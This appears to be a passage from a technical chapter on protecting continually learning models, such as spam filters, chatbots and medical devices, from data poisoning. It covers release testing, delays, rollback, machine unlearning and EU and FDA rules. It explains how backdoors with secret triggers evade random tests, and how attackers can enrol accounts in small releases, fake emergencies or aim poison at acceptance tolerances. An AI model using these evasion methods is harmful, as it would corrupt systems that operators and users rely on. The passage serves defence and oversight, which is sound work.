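It is unclear how tight the certificates are for classifiers. Bose and colleagues tried three kinds of attack, poisoning 1% to 5% of the data, and the damage always stayed below the certified limit. The damage from the worst possible attack lies somewhere between what they measured and that limit. They plot both but don't report the size of the gap, and a large gap could mean either a loose certificate or weak attacks.

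The assumption of a fixed 5% chance of poison at each step also doesn't describe an attacker who sends no poison for a month and then supplies a whole batch of it. Measuring error as a long-run average can hide a short, serious failure. If a spam filter fails completely for one hour in every 1,000, its average error rises by at most 0.1 percentage points, even though that hour may be all a spammer needs.

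Bose and colleagues also use the certificate to choose a learner's settings, such as its learning rate. They look for settings that minimise

ordinary loss + κ × certified damage

where κ sets how much accuracy the operator will give up for protection. The ordinary loss is an average over all honest data, so it hardly registers harm to a small group. If 1% of users see their error rate rise from 10% to 50%, the overall rate rises by only 0.4 percentage points. To find out what the protection costs those users, an operator would have to measure their errors separately.

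## Testing, delaying and reversing updates

Some poisoned data will get past any filter, and the limits on influence described above reduce the damage without ruling it out. An operator can still keep a bad update from reaching users, or reverse it afterwards. Both are easier if the copy of the model that learns is separate from the copy that people use.

### From candidate to release

Suppose a mail provider updates its spam filter once a day. The live filter stays unchanged while a copy trains on the day's reports and becomes the candidate for release. The provider tests the candidate on messages its staff collected and labelled. It then runs the candidate on live mail without acting on the results and compares its decisions with those of the current filter. If the candidate's decisions look reasonable, it sorts mail for 1% of customers for a day or two, then for 10%, then for everyone.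 The provider keeps the old checkpoint so it can restore the previous filter if something goes wrong.

The first test needs data that outsiders can't influence. Suppose the provider instead tested the one-word filter on recent customer reports, including a spammer's claim that a message containing "refund" three times was legitimate. The old filter, at θ = 0.2, scores the message 0.6 and sends it to the junk folder, which the test counts as a mistake. A poisoned candidate at θ = 0.12 scores it 0.36 and delivers it, which the test counts as correct, so the spammer's report would make the poisoned filter look like an improvement.

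The US Food and Drug Administration's 2024 guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, also recommends testing an AI-enabled device on data that the model never encountered in training. These data should generally come from different sites than the training data.

A test can share a bias with the training data even when nobody is attacking. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o, for example, used the same kind of user rating that training had rewarded. Developers can guard against this by adding measures that training doesn't reward, such as specialists' judgements of whether the model's advice was sound. They should also decide in advance which results will block a release, because otherwise good ratings from many users can outweigh a few testers' unease.

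How the provider chooses customers for the small release matters too. If a spammer holds 500 of the provider's million accounts and the provider picks 10,000 at random, about five of those picked will be his. If it asks for volunteers, he can enrol all 500 and praise the poisoned candidate. He can also use the enrolled accounts to find out early whether his poison worked.

### What random tests miss

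If a fault shows on a fraction p of prompts, the chance that n randomly chosen prompts all miss it is

(1 − p)^n

If a fault appears on 1 prompt in 1,000, a tester has a 37% chance of missing it with 1,000 random prompts and a 5% chance with 3,000. As a rule of thumb, if a fault appears on a fraction p of prompts, a tester needs about 3/p random prompts for a 95% chance of finding it. For a fault on 1 prompt in 100,000, that is 300,000 prompts. A chatbot that answers 100 million prompts a day would produce the same fault 1,000 times a day.

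These figures hold only if the tester recognises the fault. An automatic check that only tests whether a program works will pass insecure code that works every time.

A small release tests an update on far more prompts than most test sets contain. With 1% of that chatbot's traffic, the candidate answers a million prompts a day, so the fault on 1 prompt in 100,000 appears about ten times a day. But if only one affected user in 100 reports it, the first report takes about ten days on average. An operator who waits two days for reports before extending the release would miss the fault about 82% of the time.

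A backdoor with a secret trigger can escape all of these tests, and adding more random tests helps little. If the trigger is a pair of words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 2.5 billion possible pairs. A million tests that each try a different pair would have a 1 in 2,500 chance of including the right one.

The operator of an adaptive model has a better idea of where to look for a trigger than the operator of a static one, because the attacker normally has to put the trigger into the data that the model learns from. The operator can take unusual phrases from each day's reports and test the candidate on them. Testing 20,000 new phrases a day is feasible. But this works only for triggers that a program can pick out, and it would probably miss one made of ordinary details, such as the shared patient profile in the fake cure example. In federated learning, the server can't run this test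 because it doesn't have the phrases.

### Small losses that add up

Operators often accept a candidate that scores slightly below the current version, because small differences can be due to chance. If two models each have a true accuracy of 80% and are tested on separate sets of 1,000 questions, their scores will typically differ by nearly two points. Testing both models on the same questions reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

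Suppose a developer therefore accepts any checkpoint that keeps at least 99.5% of the previous one's performance. At one checkpoint every five hours, about the pace of Cursor's Composer, there are 144 in 30 days. Without failing a single test, the model could end the month with

0.995^144 ≈ 0.49

or 49% of its original performance. Such an unbroken run of losses is unlikely by accident, since developers train models to improve them. An attacker who knew the tolerance could aim for it, though.

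The developer can prevent this by comparing every candidate with a fixed reference, such as the last version that staff tested thoroughly. After 20 steps of 0.5%, a model that started at 80% would be at about 72%, a far larger drop than chance would explain.

US law applies a similar rule when a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new medical device by comparing it with an existing one. The FDA says the manufacturer must use the version of the existing device from before any changes made under an update plan. An updated version can be used for comparison only after the agency has cleared it in a later submission.

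As spammers move to new scams, a fixed reference such as last year's filter becomes easy to beat, so the mail provider also has to test candidates on recently labelled mail. Test questions also become less reliable with reuse, because a developer who keeps every change that raises the score gradually fits the model to those questions. The developer would need a second, rarely used set to notice this.

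Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each test has a 1 in 20 chance of flagging a harmless candidate, 144 tests a month will produce about seven false alarms. Staff who have to investigate that many may start approving flagged candidates without checking them.

### What delay buys and what it costs

Evidence of an attack often arrives after the poisoned data. For example, another team may ban the accounts that supplied the data over a different violation, or a bank may learn weeks later which payments were fraudulent. An operator can therefore hold new data for a fixed period before training on it.

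Suppose the mail provider's staff have a 20% chance each day of discovering a campaign of false reports. The chance that they haven't discovered it after d days is 0.8^d, which is 80% after one day, 21% after seven and 4% after 14, so the second week of delay prevents much less harm than the first.

While reports are on hold, the filter learns nothing from the honest ones. If 10,000 messages a day from a new scam get past the filter, a seven-day hold lets through 70,000 before the first reports about that scam have any effect. Waiting does less harm at a bank whose fraud labels take weeks to confirm, because early labels are often wrong.

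The delay also slows repair, because if poison gets through, the honest reports that would counteract it have to wait seven days too. Rollback is faster, since the operator has already tested the older checkpoint and can restore it without another hold.

It is better to hold data than finished candidates, because the provider can delete any false reports it finds before a model learns from them. If it has already trained a candidate on them, it has to discard that candidate and every later one built on it. With a checkpoint every five hours and a seven-day hold, 33 candidates could be waiting. But holding data for a week would make it stale for a system like Cursor's, which has to learn from the current model's responses.

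Most operators will want a way to skip the delay in an emergency, and an attacker can exploit this by faking one. He might flood the provider with reports of an apparent new scam so that staff rush his data into training. The provider would be safer blocking the scam with a temporary rule while holding the reports for the usual delay.

Delaying an update doesn't help if nothing reveals the attack in the meantime. A backdoor may cause no complaints until the attacker uses it, and the attacker can easily wait longer than an operator would be willing to hold the update.

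### Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint

An operator can roll back only to checkpoints it has kept, but storage seldom limits how many it can keep. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 144 checkpoints need about 7.8 terabytes. To resume training exactly where it left off, the operator also has to save the training algorithm's internal state, which can make each checkpoint several times larger.

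The operator then has to work out which checkpoint is clean. If the fault is easy to reproduce, staff can test a checkpoint from the middle of the month, then one from the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Eight tests are enough to find the first bad checkpoint among 144 if the fault, once it appeared, stayed in every later checkpoint.

After gradual poisoning, it is hard to tell which checkpoint to restore. In Pang and colleagues' simulation, accuracy looked normal for 1,000 updates before it collapsed. A checkpoint from just before the collapse would still contain the effects of the attacker's preparation, so the same clean batch of data would make the model fail again. The operator would have to restore a checkpoint from before the preparation began, but couldn't tell from the accuracy record when that was.

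Rollback also discards what the model learned from clean data. Suppose poisoned data enters with update 40 and staff discover it after update 100. Restoring checkpoint 39 removes 61 updates, or almost 13 days of learning at five hours per update, although only one of them was poisoned. The operator can recover the rest by repeating the training without the poisoned data.

Repeating the training requires a record of which data went into each update, in what order and with what settings. If the record includes the account behind each item, the operator can remove everything a malicious account supplied. If it doesn't, the operator may have to discard everything that arrived after checkpoint 39. With secure aggregation, the operator can remove only whole rounds. These records can contain personal data, and an operator that deletes raw messages after 30 days for privacy can't repeat older updates.

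When a model learns from users' reactions, the operator has to remove both the attacker's data and honest users' reactions to the responses it affected. Suppose a poisoned coding assistant starts to suggest an insecure package, and honest users accept it. Those acceptances would train a restored model to make the same suggestion. To find the affected reactions, the operator needs a record of which checkpoint produced each response.

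### Removing poison without full retraining

Repeating weeks of training for a large model can be expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to remove the influence of particular data, a process called machine unlearning.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed an exact method for removing a training record's influence. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' answers. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model that learned from it. With ten parts, removing one record takes at most about a tenth of the computation of full retraining.

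Splitting the data saves no retraining if an attacker's data end up in every part. If 200 false ratings are distributed among ten parts at random, every part will almost certainly contain some, and the developer has to retrain all ten models. Assigning each account permanently to one part would limit how many models an attacker with a few accounts could affect, but an attacker with hundreds could still affect all ten. Each model also learns from only a tenth of the data, which usually makes it less accurate.

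Approximate methods instead adjust the existing weights, for example by taking gradient steps that increase the loss on the unwanted examples. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) reports tests of several such methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods failed against several kinds of poisoning even with a fairly large computing budget, and the paper concludes that they currently offer limited benefit over retraining.

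All of these methods also depend on finding the poison. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), Goel, Prabhu and colleagues studied cases where the developer had identified only some of it. Most methods, even retraining from scratch without the known poison, worked only if the developer had found most of the manipulated data. One method, which weakens the parameters that matter most to the identified examples, had limited success when the developer had found only a small portion.

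Souly and colleagues' results suggest why removing only some of the poisoned documents is unreliable. If 250 are enough to plant a backdoor, an operator who removes 700 of 1,000 leaves 300, which is still enough.

Further training on clean data can slowly weaken a backdoor, but an operator who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether the backdoor is gone. Hu and Duan's 2026 defence avoids this problem by restoring the earlier model before the poisoned one has learned much that is useful. The evidence so far favours rollback with good records over repairing a poisoned model in place.

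### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has specific rules for systems that keep learning, but they cover only uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring and biometric identification. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, part of an online guide to the Act, these systems must be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and remain consistently so throughout their lifecycle. The provider must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. This gives customers a fixed figure to judge the system against as it changes, although the article sets no minimum.

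Providers of systems that keep learning must eliminate feedback loops, which the article defines as possibly biased outputs influencing the system's later inputs, or reduce the risk of them as far as possible. Honest users could create such a loop by accepting a poisoned suggestion. The article also requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve data poisoning. Backup plans are one suggested way to achieve robustness, and a tested older checkpoint could presumably serve as a backup.

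The article's terms don't exactly match those in the research literature. It uses "model poisoning" to mean tampering with pre-trained components, whereas in federated learning the term refers to participants sending malicious updates. Its security requirement concerns "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities, and it is less clear how this applies to a customer who is allowed to rate responses but does so dishonestly.

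Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. Continual learning would be impractical if every update counted as one, so *Article 43* exempts changes to a learning system and its performance that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. By contrast, a new operating system or software architecture can require a new assessment under *Recital 128*. The exemption would probably not cover an attacker's backdoor, since the provider could hardly claim to have planned for it, but the provider would have to discover the backdoor before it could seek a new assessment.

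None of these requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, sets the following dates.

| System | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including biometrics and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only if their designs change significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A provider might argue that ordinary learning changes a system's weights but not its design, which could keep an older adaptive system outside Article 15 for years. Some systems that meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but they must still meet its accuracy and robustness requirements,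 including the duty to control feedback loops.

The Act leaves most practical decisions to the provider. Article 15 doesn't specify how many tests to run, how long to hold data, how many checkpoints to keep or how much an update may reduce performance. For most uses in Annex III, the provider also carries out its own conformity assessment. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, which may settle some of these points.

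### What the FDA expects of medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 lets manufacturers ask the agency to approve planned changes in advance, in a predetermined change control plan.

The FDA says the plan should describe each intended change, the methods for developing, testing and releasing it, and its benefits and risks. It should also state how often updates will happen, whether they are automatic, and whether every device changes in the same way or each hospital's device adapts separately. For automatic updates, the agency suggests that manufacturers limit how far the device may change.

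The manufacturer sets the criteria for passing a test before making the update. Suppose a plan lets a skin cancer detector retrain on new images as long as it still finds at least 90% of the cancers in a separate test set. If it starts at 95% and every update reduces its performance by 0.5%, the eleventh takes it below 90%, and the manufacturer can't release that update under the plan. The plan should also consider patients of different ages, sexes, ethnicities and disease severity, because an overall average could hide harm to a small group.

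Significant changes that depart from the plan probably need a new submission, and the FDA can seize devices or seek an injunction if a manufacturer breaks the rules. The guidance isn't binding, so a manufacturer may propose another approach that meets the law. The current edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three-part plan. *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) dates this edition to 18 August 2025.

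The FDA's approach involves more outside scrutiny than self-assessment under the AI Act, because the agency reviews a manufacturer's tests and limits before the first update. But the manufacturer still proposes those tests and limits, gathers the data and decides whether each later update passes. If poisoned scans caused the detector to miss cancers in images with a particular mark, it could still meet every accuracy target in the plan as long as no test image had that mark.
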